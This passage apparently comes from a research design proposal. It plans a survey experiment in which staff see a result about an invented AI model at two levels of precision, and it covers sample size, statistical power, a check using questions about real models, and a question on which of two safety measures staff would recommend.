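Six hundred staff would see a result, 300 at each level of precision. That is enough to detect a difference of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation between the two levels. The sample would reliably detect interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, only if they were about twice that large, so the public sample would be better for studying them.

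Researchers should also ask participants about real AI models. A result about an invented model is no evidence about real ones, so if those answers changed too, participants would be reacting to the mention of danger or trying to please the researchers. Finally, researchers could ask staff which of two safety measures they would recommend, to see whether those who changed their beliefs also changed their advice. *What policymakers want* (2026) used a similar method, varying details such as sample size and cost at random and asking policymakers which of two programmes they would pilot or adopt.
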